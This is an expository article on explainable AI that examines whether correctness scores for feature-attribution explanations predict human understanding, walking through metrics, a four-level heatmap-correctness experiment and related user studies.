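# Whether correct explanations guarantee that users understand an AI model's decisions

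## What correctness scores measure and what it means to understand a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the decisions of AI models understandable to people. Many models, especially neural networks, turn an input into an output through too many learned calculations for anyone to follow by reading them. A hospital can use a model that flags cancer in X-ray images, or a company can use one that ranks job applicants, even though no one on the staff can say why a particular image or applicant got its result. In response, researchers have developed hundreds of methods that produce explanations for these decisions.

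An explanation can misdescribe the model, or describe it accurately without helping the reader understand it. Researchers mostly test for accuracy. They compute a score, without human participants, that estimates how closely an explanation reflects what drives the model's decision, and they treat higher-scoring explanations as better. Far fewer studies have examined whether these explanations help people understand the model.

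### Feature attribution

Feature attribution is the most common type of explanation, according to Nauta, Trienes and colleagues' (2022) review of 312 papers, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. It scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a moment in a recording, by how much that part contributed to the model's output.

Suppose a model scores job applicants on three yes-or-no items: a relevant degree (*a*), work experience (*b*) and a reference (*c*). Each item counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. The model computes

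f = 3a + 2b + c

and recommends an interview for anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant who has all three items gets 6 points, and a feature attribution for that applicant would assign 3 to the degree, 2 to the experience and 1 to the reference. If a designer shades the three lines of the application form accordingly, with the degree darkest, the attribution becomes a heatmap. Over an image, researchers call the same thing a saliency map.

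Here anyone could read the attribution off the formula. A neural network has no formula like this, so attribution methods have to estimate each feature's contribution. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players, with the features as the players. Gradient-based methods measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each feature.

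A contribution also depends on the baseline it is measured against, so different attributions for the same prediction can each be correct for their own baseline. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that most measures of importance compare the model's prediction with its prediction for a baseline input, such as an all-black image or the average row of a table. The baseline in the hiring example was an applicant with none of the three items. If the company compares instead with an applicant who has only work experience, the contributions become 3, 0 and 1, because experience no longer sets the two people apart.

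Correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's decision. It differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer detector trained on images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre supplies most of the cancer cases and prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, so the model may learn to look for the timestamp. A correct heatmap would then highlight the corner of the image. A doctor would probably find that absurd and prefer a heatmap that highlights the tissue, even though that heatmap would be wrong about the model.

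### Computed scores and tests with people

The usual classification of ways to evaluate explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which distinguishes three types by how much they involve people. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task with the explanation, as when doctors make diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead of relying on human judgement, a program computes how well the explanation meets a formal definition of a good explanation. Correctness scores belong to this last type.

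Correctness scores appeal to researchers partly for practical reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that experiments with people require time, money and an ethics board's approval, and a machine learning laboratory may have none of these. Correctness is also easier to formalise than comprehension. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) require an explanation both to make sense to a human user and to reflect the model accurately. They study only accuracy because, they argue, making sense depends on the vagaries of human cognition.

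A better argument for computed scores is that people who judge an explanation by how it looks tend to reward the one that matches their own reasoning. They therefore penalise a correct explanation of a model that reasons badly, as the timestamp illustrates. Nauta and colleagues report that several researchers defend computed scores for this reason. It is a reason not to ask people whether an explanation looks right, but a much weaker reason not to test what they can do after seeing it.

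Few papers on explainable AI test explanations with people rather than relying on computed scores. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested evaluation with people. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, contained a human study of some kind. Some of the 128 did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable, and 13 did not report how many participants they had.

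The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study", because it paired words such as "human" and "user" with words such as "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not with "study". Suh and colleagues note that even if the figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues reviewed papers from twelve leading conferences instead of relying on keywords in abstracts. They found that one in five of the papers that introduced a method evaluated it with users, while one in three offered only hand-picked examples. One in five is the better estimate for new methods at major conferences, though it still leaves most methods untested on the people they are for.

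Doshi-Velez and Kim considered computed scores most appropriate for kinds of explanation that experiments with people had already validated. They thought such scores could also be appropriate when a method was immature or when a human experiment would be unethical.

### Deletion scores

Most correctness scores belong to one of two families. The larger family uses perturbation, which means changing the input and observing the output. The best-known example is the deletion score. To compute it, an evaluator ranks the features by attribution, highest first, then replaces them one by one with their baseline values until none is left, running the model and recording the output after each replacement. If the attribution ranks the important features highest, the output should fall sharply after the first few replacements.

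For the applicant with all three items, and a baseline of 0, the outputs are these:

| Features removed | Correct order (degree, experience, reference) | Reverse order (reference, experience, degree) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| One | 3 | 5 |
| Two | 1 | 3 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised area under the curve | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The last row shows the area under a curve that plots each output, divided by the starting value of 6, against the share of features removed, with straight lines joining the points. The correct order gives heights of 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0, and an area of 0.39. A lower area is better, so the correct order scores best. The insertion score instead starts from the baseline and puts features back, highest-ranked first, so a higher area is better.

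No ordering can do better than 0.39 on this model, so the score is meaningful only in comparison with other explanations of the same model. The score also depends only on the order of the features. An attribution of 3, 2 and 1 and an attribution of 100, 2 and 1 both score 0.39, although as heatmaps they would give a reader very different ideas of how much experience counts.

Deletion can also misjudge a feature that the model does use. Zhou and colleagues give the case of a model that responds when either of two features is present. Suppose the hiring model recommends anyone who has a degree or experience, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the recommendation, so whichever is removed first looks useless. A variant of the test removes the top-ranked features from the training data and trains a new model, on the assumption that accuracy will fall if those features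 mattered. Zhou and colleagues show that this can mislead as well. If the original model relied on one feature and the new model does equally well with another, accuracy doesn't fall, and the test rejects a correct attribution.

Removing part of an input can also make the input unnatural. An applicant without a degree is still an ordinary applicant, but a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in a typical network's training data. The output may change because the picture is strange rather than because those pixels mattered.

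*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs can distort deletion and insertion scores. Zhang and colleagues set the networks' weights by hand, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. The task was to name the dominant colour among the patches in an image. One version of the network ignored unfamiliar colours, while the other reacted to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They then ranked a set of attribution methods by deletion score and by insertion score, and compared each ranking with the true one, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the network that ignored unfamiliar colours, the correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. For the unpredictable network, it fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion, which makes the insertion ranking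 worthless in that setting. Zhang and colleagues concede that a hand-built colour counter is very different from a network people would deploy, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But even in conditions chosen to be easy, a correlation of 0.61 is weak support for relying on deletion scores.

### Overlap scores

The other family compares the explanation with a ground-truth explanation, a known list of the input parts that determine the decision. For example, a stretch of 30 points in a time series (a sequence of measurements, such as a heart trace) might determine the model's output. A heatmap might highlight 30 points, 21 of which fall inside that stretch.

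Precision is the share of the highlight that lies in the true region, which is 21 out of 30, or 0.70. Recall is the share of the true region that the highlight covers, which is also 21 out of 30. Intersection over union divides the number of shared points by the number of points in either set. There are 30 + 30 − 21 = 39 points in either set, so the result is 21/39, or 0.54. The same heatmap scores 0.70 or 0.54, depending on the formula.

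The choice of formula can also change which explanation scores higher, so a correctness score of 0.70 means little unless the reader knows which metric produced it. Suppose a second heatmap highlights 60 points, including the whole true stretch. Its recall is 1.0, and its precision and intersection over union are both 0.50. It scores much higher than the first heatmap on recall but lower on the other two measures. Zhou and colleagues point out that an explanation that highlights everything always has perfect recall.

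The main limitation of this family is that it needs a ground truth. Nobody knows which features a real model uses, which is why people want an explanation, so researchers have to construct cases in which they know the answer. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of birds and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered the images of one class, for instance with a watermark or a blur. A model that reaches high accuracy on such data must be using the alteration, so a correct attribution should fall almost entirely on the altered area. None of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. The best, SHAP, placed 69% of its attribution on altered areas that covered 40% of the image on average. A random heatmap would have placed about 40% there.

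Even when researchers design the dataset, they can't be sure which features the model uses. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and objects at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A correct heatmap of that network would lose points on an overlap score based on the designed list, because it would leave out the centre. The bird experiment has less of this problem because random labels leave the model nothing else to use, but it still guarantees only that the model uses something inside the altered area, not that it uses the whole area. Researchers can remove the doubt by setting the weights by hand, but then they are studying networks that nobody uses.

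### Disagreement between scores

Given these weaknesses, it would help if several scores agreed. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested whether they do, using images from two standard collections. They ranked nine attribution methods with 14 metrics, six of which measure correctness by perturbation. They also added three dummy heatmaps that have no connection with the model's reasoning: random noise, the output of a simple edge detector, and a fixed blob in the middle of the image.

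No two of the six correctness scores agreed to a statistically significant degree on every model and dataset. Replacing removed pixels with white or random noise instead of black reordered most of the rankings. For the deletion score, which Stassin and colleagues call pixel flipping, the correlation between rankings under different replacement values sometimes fell below 0.2. With only twelve methods to rank, moderate agreement can easily miss statistical significance, so the lack of consistently significant agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. It is harder to explain away the fact that none of the six scores reliably ranked the dummies at the bottom, and that on one of the networks the deletion score gave the random-noise dummy a good rank.

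Scores from different families are even less likely to agree because they measure different things. A deletion score depends on the order of the features and on how the output changes as they are removed, while an overlap score in its simplest form depends only on which features the explanation selects. For the model that accepts either a degree or experience, a heatmap that highlights both gets a full overlap score, but deleting the first feature does not change the output. Both scores are calculated correctly, but each estimates correctness under its own assumptions, so a claim that "the explanation scored well" is incomplete without them.

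### What it means to understand a model

Understanding is harder to define than correctness, and researchers in explainable AI have often used the word without defining it. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating it as a set of abilities a person has with respect to a system. They sort these abilities into six clusters, roughly from least to most demanding: recognising what an output refers to, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to change the result, explaining how the result arises, and designing such a system.

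Three abilities matter most for judging explanations, and the original hiring model shows how they differ. Someone who can predict the model's decisions will say that an applicant with a degree and a reference, but no experience, gets an interview, since 3 + 1 makes 4. Someone who can state the rule will say that the model recommends people who have a degree and at least one of the other two items. Someone who can answer what-if questions will say that an applicant with experience and a reference, who fails with 3 points, would have passed only by also having a degree. The user is meant to learn this decision rule, the pattern by which the model assigns its outputs, and each ability is a different way of showing that they have learned it.

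A person may have one of these abilities without the others. Speith and colleagues note that people can learn to predict a system by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it works inside, whereas intervening usually requires knowing which variable to change. Which ability a person needs depends on the situation. In their example, a rejected applicant called April needs to assess the decision if she wants to know whether it was fair, but she needs to know what to change if she means to apply again. The definition is already used in work on software requirements, where *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) states that a person understands something if and only if they have one or more of the relevant abilities. Taken literally, that is very lenient, since being able to read the output would be enough. The definition is useful only when a study specifies which ability it refers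 to.

Philosophers have objected that abilities don't always match understanding. A person might understand how a model works but lack the words to explain it, or repeat an explanation without understanding it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) similarly notes that someone can simulate a process they have observed without understanding what underlies it. Speith and colleagues answer that repeating an explanation is not really explaining and a lucky guess is not really predicting, and that a careful test can expose both, for example by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to predict many varied cases. They allow that a demanding philosopher may still regard abilities as fallible signs of understanding. Defining understanding by abilities has one clear benefit for research. It rules out self-reported understanding as a measure, because people's sense that they understand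 something doesn't prove they can do anything with it.

Prediction is the ability that researchers test most directly. In forward simulation, a task described by Doshi-Velez and Kim, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when that output is wrong. A participant who predicts 16 of 20 outputs correctly has a forward simulation accuracy of 80%. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and identifies a change to the input that would produce a different one. Forward simulation has weaknesses, but it produces a score that researchers can compare with a correctness score.

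### The assumption behind the scores

Researchers who present a higher correctness score as evidence of a better explanation assume that users' understanding rises with correctness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, state this assumption explicitly and test it in an experiment that sets correctness at chosen levels. Two stronger claims often accompany this assumption and need separate treatment.

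Correctness is necessary for understanding if nobody comes to understand a model from an incorrect explanation, and sufficient if everyone who sees a correct explanation understands the model. People who learn the decision rule from a flawed explanation refute necessity, while people who study a flawless one and still cannot predict the model refute sufficiency. Even if both claims are false, more correct explanations can still help more people understand. For example, if 30% of people understood a model from a poor explanation and 50% from a perfect one, correctness would have helped, although it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

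Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, treat correctness and intelligibility (how well the intended user can understand the explanation) as independent properties. They argue that a useful explanation needs a minimum of both, so correctness alone is never sufficient. They acknowledge that some researchers dispute the need for a minimum level of correctness, because an approximate explanation may give particular users all the understanding that a particular task requires.

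Their framework also shows why these claims are hard to test. Success at forward simulation depends on both the explanation being correct and the person understanding it. When participants fail, the result alone does not show which was missing, and a correctness score is too uncertain an estimate to determine this. To separate the two, an experimenter has to know the ground truth in advance and control how far the explanation departs from it.

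## An experiment that set explanation correctness at four levels

Baer and colleagues met both conditions by using artificial curves and an invented classifier that always follows one known rule, instead of a real model. Because they knew the rule and drew the explanations themselves, they could decide how incorrect each explanation was. They then gave 200 online participants explanations at one of four levels of correctness and tested how well each person could predict the classifier's decisions.

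### The task

Each curve had 200 points and was the sum of a random walk and a feature. The random walk was a line that moved up or down by a small random amount at every step, with a step size of 0.15. The feature was 30 points long, and the program added it at a random position. It was a peak of height 1 in Class A and a valley of depth 1 in Class B, and the classifier used only this difference to decide the class.

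*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes the software that builds such curves and records where each feature lies. The experiment used no trained network, which might have relied on something else, so the recorded position was by definition what drove the decision.

Participants would have struggled to classify the curves without a heatmap, because a random walk also has peaks and valleys. Over 30 steps of 0.15, it typically drifts by about 0.15 × √30, or 0.8, which is nearly the height of the planted feature. Baer and colleagues chose these settings so that the feature would not stand out. The heatmap showed participants which stretch of the curve mattered by colouring it.

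Participants could not tell the class from the heatmap alone either. Its colours marked only a position, which was random in both classes, and the program coloured peaks and valleys the same way. To predict well, participants had to find the coloured stretch, see whether the curve rose or dipped there, and learn from feedback which shape went with which class.

All participants first passed a comprehension check, then did 20 training trials with feedback, followed by 20 test trials. Each phase had equal numbers of curves from the two classes, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Baer and colleagues had preregistered forward simulation accuracy on the test trials as their main measure.

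### How the heatmaps went wrong

The program started each heatmap from a list of 200 numbers, with 1 for each point inside the feature and 0 for each point outside. For a fully correct explanation, it used this list unchanged. For a less correct one, it first shifted the block of ones left or right. A shift of 9 points leaves 21 of the 30 highlighted points on the feature, which gives the 70% level. The other two levels were 85% and 55%.

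The program then added noise, because real attributions are rarely so clean. It picked 30% of the points at random, changed each by a random amount of up to 0.8, downwards inside the block and upwards outside it, and smoothed the result. It did the same at all four levels, so the heatmaps had the same colour intensity and texture and differed only in the position of the block.

The percentages therefore describe where the block sat, and other overlap scores would give the same heatmaps different numbers. One of the scores in Baer's software, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of attribution that falls inside the true region. With the noise settings above, a "100% correct" heatmap has about 30 × 0.88 = 26.4 units of attribution inside the feature and 170 × 0.12 = 20.4 units scattered outside it, so it scores only 0.56. At the 55% level the score would be about 0.34. A developer whose method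 scores 0.70 on some published metric can't use this experiment's results at 70% to predict how well users will do. Baer and colleagues say that nobody knows where current methods fall on their scale.

### Accuracy at each level

Accuracy fell as correctness fell, and it was modest even at the top:

| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Average number right out of 20 |
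|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 13.8 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 10.9 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 10.5 |

Baer and colleagues had planned five comparisons between these groups, and they ran two statistical tests for each. The first tested whether the group with the less correct explanations did worse. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that it did.

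A large p-value on that test does not show that the groups did equally well. Any difference may be too small to matter, or a small or highly variable sample may have failed to reveal a real one, and we can't tell which from the p-value alone. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating a large p-value as proof of equality one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

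The second test, a non-inferiority test, deals with this. Medical researchers use such tests to check whether a cheaper or gentler treatment is nearly as good as the standard one. As Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, researchers first fix a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and then check whether the data rule out a loss that big. Baer and colleagues set the margin at 0.10, or two extra errors in 20 trials. A small p-value on this test means that any loss is probably smaller than the margin.

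| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | p, any loss | p, loss smaller than 0.10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.206 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | 0.0001 | 0.886 | Loss |
| 55% against 100% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | 0.00002 | 0.956 | Loss |
| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | 0.006 | 0.267 | Loss |
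| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | 0.232 | 0.001 | No loss as large as 0.10 |

The comparison of 85% with 100% failed both tests. The best estimate is a loss of 0.066, a little over one extra error in 20 trials, with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.135 to a gain of about 0.003. Tomek and colleagues recommend a 90% interval here because it matches two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The interval includes both no loss and a loss larger than the margin, so the experiment is not evidence either that 85% correctness is good enough or that the last 15% matters. Axelsson warns that inconclusive results like this are especially open to favourable spin.

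Baer and colleagues call the three losses in the table "meaningful reductions", which is slightly stronger than what the tests establish. They define the term to mean that accuracy fell and that the fall might be 0.10 or more. In the comparison of 70% with 85%, the true loss could be as small as 0.02. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* describes the same pattern in medicine, where a treatment can be shown to be worse than the standard one even though the shortfall may still be within the accepted margin.

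Making five comparisons raises the odds that at least one will be significant by chance. Baer and colleagues did not correct for this, reasoning that each comparison addressed a separate question. All three losses would still be significant under the strictest common correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by five and so requires a p-value below 0.01.

### Where the threshold lies

Baer and colleagues place the threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% and say they cannot tell where. The experiment doesn't support a threshold at exactly 70%, even though accuracy in the table appears to hold up at 85%, drop at 70% and then stay flat. The estimated loss from 100% to 85% was 0.066, nearly the same as the 0.081 loss from 85% to 70%. Only the second loss was statistically significant, largely because scores in the 100% group varied so much.

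The flat stretch from 70% to 55% also has a simpler explanation than users' indifference to further errors, which is that the 70% group was already close to guessing. That group's accuracy averaged 0.544, and guessing gives 0.50, so accuracy could fall only about 0.044 before reaching chance. It could have dropped by another 0.10 only if the worse heatmaps had misled people into doing worse than guessing. The non-inferiority test was therefore almost certain to come out as it did.

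The four averages fit a steady decline that levels off at the floor about as well as they fit a sudden break. The distribution of individual scores makes a stronger case for a threshold, but it is a different kind of evidence from the five planned comparisons. Baer and colleagues registered only the accuracy measure as their primary outcome and present most of what follows as exploratory. Such findings help explain what happened, but nobody had committed in advance to what would count as a positive result.

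### Learners and non-learners

Mean accuracy in the 100% group was 0.690, but few participants scored close to that. Scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, an accuracy of 0.80 or more. Someone who was guessing would do that about six times in a thousand, so luck can't explain 23 such scores. If the other 28 participants had all been guessing, the 23 would need to have averaged about 0.92 to produce the group's mean.

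Fewer than half the people who received fully correct explanations learned to predict the classifier's decisions well, in a task with one rule and two classes. This is the experiment's clearest result on whether correctness is sufficient, because the design ruled out three other causes of failure: an inaccurate explanation, an unreliable correctness score and a model that used some unexpected feature.

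Lower correctness mostly changed how many people were in the high cluster. The 85% group still had some high scorers, but no clear gap separated them from the rest. At 70% and 55%, nobody scored above 0.75. The average score fell by 0.146 between 100% and 70% because the high cluster disappeared, not because each person made about three more mistakes.

Research on how people learn categories makes this pattern less surprising. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, reanalysed two experiments in which participants sorted simple images by a hidden rule. They lined up each participant's record at the moment that person began to succeed. Accuracy jumped from about 0.55 to about 0.96 between one block of six trials and the next. Participants made this jump at different times, so the usual method of averaging everyone from the first trial would have produced a smooth upward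 curve that matched no one's experience.

Baer and colleagues plotted average accuracy over the 20 training trials. The 100% group's accuracy rose over the first five trials and was reliably above chance by the seventh. The other three groups never got reliably above chance during training. The researchers suggest that participants who learned the pattern did so fairly early. The average curve is weak evidence for this, since it would also rise gradually if some people found the rule at trial 4 and others at trial 18.

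Some of the non-learners may have run out of trials. Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025), in *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, gave 44 people 160 trials on a task with a two-part rule. Participants typically performed at chance for many trials, then moved from guessing to success in about five. When the same people had to memorise individual items, the change took about 28 trials. The rule was harder than peak or valley, and the feedback was misleading a fifth of the time, so the number of trials people needed doesn't carry over to the experiment by Baer and colleagues. But a person still at chance after 20 trials may be about to find the rule, and Baer and colleagues ended their experiment too soon to find out.

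### The rules people described

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern they thought the AI used. They coded an answer as correct if it referred to localised peaks or valleys, and as incorrect if it referred to something else, such as the overall trend, the variability of the curve or the location of the highlighting.

| Participants who described | At 100% correctness | At 85% | At 70% | At 55% |
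|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | 14 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| An incorrect rule | 31 | 25 | 37 | 33 |
| No rule | 6 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

The number of people who correctly described the rule dropped sharply between 85% and 70% correctness. Predicting requires a person to know the rule and apply it with a misplaced heatmap, while describing requires only knowing it. Since correct descriptions almost disappeared along with accurate predictions, the misplaced heatmaps probably stopped people from learning the rule, rather than just making a known rule harder to use. Between 100% and 85%, the number of correct descriptions rose from 14 to 17, but the groups were too small for that difference to mean much.

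The two measures often gave different results for the same person. At 100% correctness, 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule also reached 0.80. But 11 of the 23 people who reached 0.80 did not state the rule: nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. So 23 people in this group understood the classifier if understanding means being able to predict it, but 12 did if it also requires stating the rule.

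There are at least two ways to explain those 11 people. They may have learned to match the shape under the colour with a class but been unable to put this into words, which is plausible for a pattern as abstract as a local bump in a jagged line. Or they may have learned to use the explanation without forming an accurate idea of how the classifier worked. One open-ended question at the end of a session can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Baer and colleagues suggest interviews or asking people to think aloud as they work.

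At 85% correctness, the mismatch was mainly in the other direction. Of the 17 people who stated the rule, only 8 reached 0.80. Some of the other nine may have been counted only because a brief mention of "peaks" could be coded as correct. Others may have known the rule but looked for the peak in slightly the wrong place. The eight who did both learned the rule from explanations that were measurably wrong, so they did not need perfect correctness, although nothing similar happened at 70%.

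Another 23 people described only the heatmap or the highlighted regions and mentioned no feature of the curve. Of these, 6 were in the group at 100% correctness, 1 at 85%, 7 at 70% and 9 at 55%. They seem to have treated the colours as the pattern to learn. The accuracy of the highlighting may not have mattered for them, since the colours carried no information about the class.

### How well people thought they understood

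Participants also rated five statements about the explanations on a five-point scale. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Yet hardly anyone in the latter two groups could predict the classifier's decisions or state its rule. Self-reported understanding fell with correctness, but much less than demonstrated understanding did.

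Baer and colleagues also correlated the ratings with accuracy. Across all participants the correlations were weak, at 0.24 or less, where 1 would be a perfect match. They ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 within the 100% group, and most were close to zero in the other groups. Splitting the 100% group at an accuracy of 0.80 gave correlations of 0.21 to 0.33 among the 23 high scorers and −0.15 to 0.10 among the rest. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be least informative among people who haven't understood, where they would matter most.

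The correlations support that conclusion less strongly than the percentages do. Someone who guesses on 20 trials will sometimes get 8 right and sometimes 13, and this luck alone produces a standard deviation of 0.11. The standard deviations in the 70% and 55% groups were 0.131 and 0.125, so most of the variation in those groups was probably luck, which ratings can't be expected to track. The same applies to the low scorers in the 100% group. It applies less to the 85% group, where accuracy really did differ between people and most ratings still failed to reflect it. Around two in five people in the 70% and 55% groups reported understanding a classifier they could not predict, and this finding doesn't depend on a correlation.

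### How far the results extend

Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment has no baseline for how well people predict without one. Correct heatmaps led to better predictions than badly misplaced ones, but the experiment doesn't show how much a correct heatmap adds to the bare curve, or whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that near-chance accuracy at the 70% and 55% correctness levels could mean that those heatmaps contained no usable information, or that they drew attention away from the feature.

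A rough calculation suggests how a misplaced heatmap could do both. It assumes that the planted peak has straight sides, and that a person who knows the rule compares the curve's height in the middle of the coloured block with its average height at the block's two ends. On average, the middle is higher by 1 if the block sits exactly on the peak, and by 1 − *s*/10 if the block has slid by *s* points. The random walk adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.15 × √7.5, or 0.41. The chance of a correct answer is then about 99% with no slide, 91% at the 85% level and 60% at the 70% level. At the 55% level it is about 20%, because one end of the block lies near the summit and the curve seems to dip in the middle.

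Real participants could use other strategies, such as looking for a bump anywhere near the colour, and their actual scores at 55% were much higher than that. But the calculation shows that the highest attainable score may be below 1 and may fall as correctness falls. Some of the accuracy may therefore have been lost because the heatmap limited what even a competent reader could see. Training people on correct heatmaps and then testing them on misplaced ones would show how much.

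The experiment also tested only one kind of incorrect explanation. In its incorrect heatmaps, a single highlighted block was shifted to one side but stayed in roughly the right area. A real method may instead highlight scattered fragments or consistently favour some irrelevant feature, and readers might cope with those errors better or worse. Baer and colleagues defined correctness by the block's position because position can be set in advance, unlike the deletion scores that most researchers use. They did not test whether the two measures capture the same thing.

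The simulated classifier was also never wrong, so a correct heatmap showed both what the AI used and what truly separated the classes. A real model can use features that don't truly separate the classes, as with the cancer detector and the timestamp, and the experiment did not test whether people would learn a rule like that. The rule in the experiment was far simpler than those of most deployed models, which probably makes the failures at 100% correctness more worrying. However, people who know a field may have useful expectations that they could not apply to this deliberately abstract task.

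The hardest result to interpret is that 28 people in the 100% correctness group did not reach 0.80. The study ran online, so some may have made little effort, and the comprehension check at the start could not prevent that. If all 28 had been careless, we could learn little about explanations from this result. But carelessness is unlikely to be the full explanation, because 31 people in the group wrote down a specific but wrong rule, which suggests that many had looked for a pattern and settled on the wrong one. Others may have misunderstood what the colours meant or needed more practice. Few can have known the rule and failed only in applying it, since just two people in the group stated the rule and scored below 0.80.

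Baer and colleagues say that they cannot decide between such explanations from their data. They point out that a correct heatmap shows which part of the curve the classifier used, but the person must still infer the rule. They propose that how an explanation is presented and what help people get in interpreting it may also matter, but they varied neither, so the experiment provides no direct evidence for this.

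## What happens when explanations are wrong or simplified

The experiment by Baer and colleagues somewhat supports the claim that correctness is necessary for understanding, because hardly anyone learned the classifier's rule at 70% or 55% correctness. Three other teams deliberately showed people wrong explanations, and all three report that this did harm, but none tested whether people understood the model.

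### Wrong explanations beside an AI's advice

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues asked 136 people to identify 12 birds each from photographs, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about the other six, and three explanations in each group of six were incorrect.

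Some participants read a one-sentence description of the bird, which might mention a yellow belly and a grey head. Morrison and colleagues counted the description as incorrect if it contradicted a bird guide's entry for the species the AI had named. The other participants saw the three training photographs most similar to the one the AI had identified. The researchers counted this set as incorrect if at least two photographs showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

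A short test beforehand divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Non-experts who read descriptions identified 48.8% of the birds when the description was correct and 42.9% when it was incorrect. Non-experts who saw photographs identified 49.3% and 36.7%. The difference was 10 answers out of 168 for descriptions and 19 out of 150 for photographs, so the correctness of the explanation made much difference only with photographs. Experts did better than the AI's 50% whether the explanations were correct or incorrect.

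Correct explanations could also mislead the experts. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if the photographs were correct. Three matching photographs of the wrong species apparently looked like good evidence for it.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the harm from incorrect explanations continues after people stop using the AI. In the study, 160 people, in four groups of 40, classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The language model GPT-4o supplied the answers and explanations, and every answer was right. The incorrect explanations justified the answer with characteristics of a different style, and the researchers avoided claims that people could see were false by glancing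 at the picture.

Participants classified 6 buildings without help, then 12 with whatever support their group received, then another 6 without help. The first column below is each group's final score minus its reported gain.

| Support in the middle stage | Before | With support | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI's answer and a correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
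| AI's answer and an incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While people had the AI's help, those given incorrect explanations scored 6.5 percentage points lower than those given correct ones (p = 0.021), a statistically significant difference of a little less than one building in 12. Since the AI was always right, participants could only get an answer wrong by overruling it.

The evidence for lasting harm is much weaker. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own, but in the final stage the group given incorrect explanations scored 9.2 points below the group given correct ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.085). Most of that gap was there at the start, when the groups were 6.7 points apart. The group with correct explanations then improved by 13.7 points and the group with incorrect ones by 11.2.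 People who had read incorrect explanations still finished 12 points above those who had received no support, probably because they could learn from the AI's correct answers.

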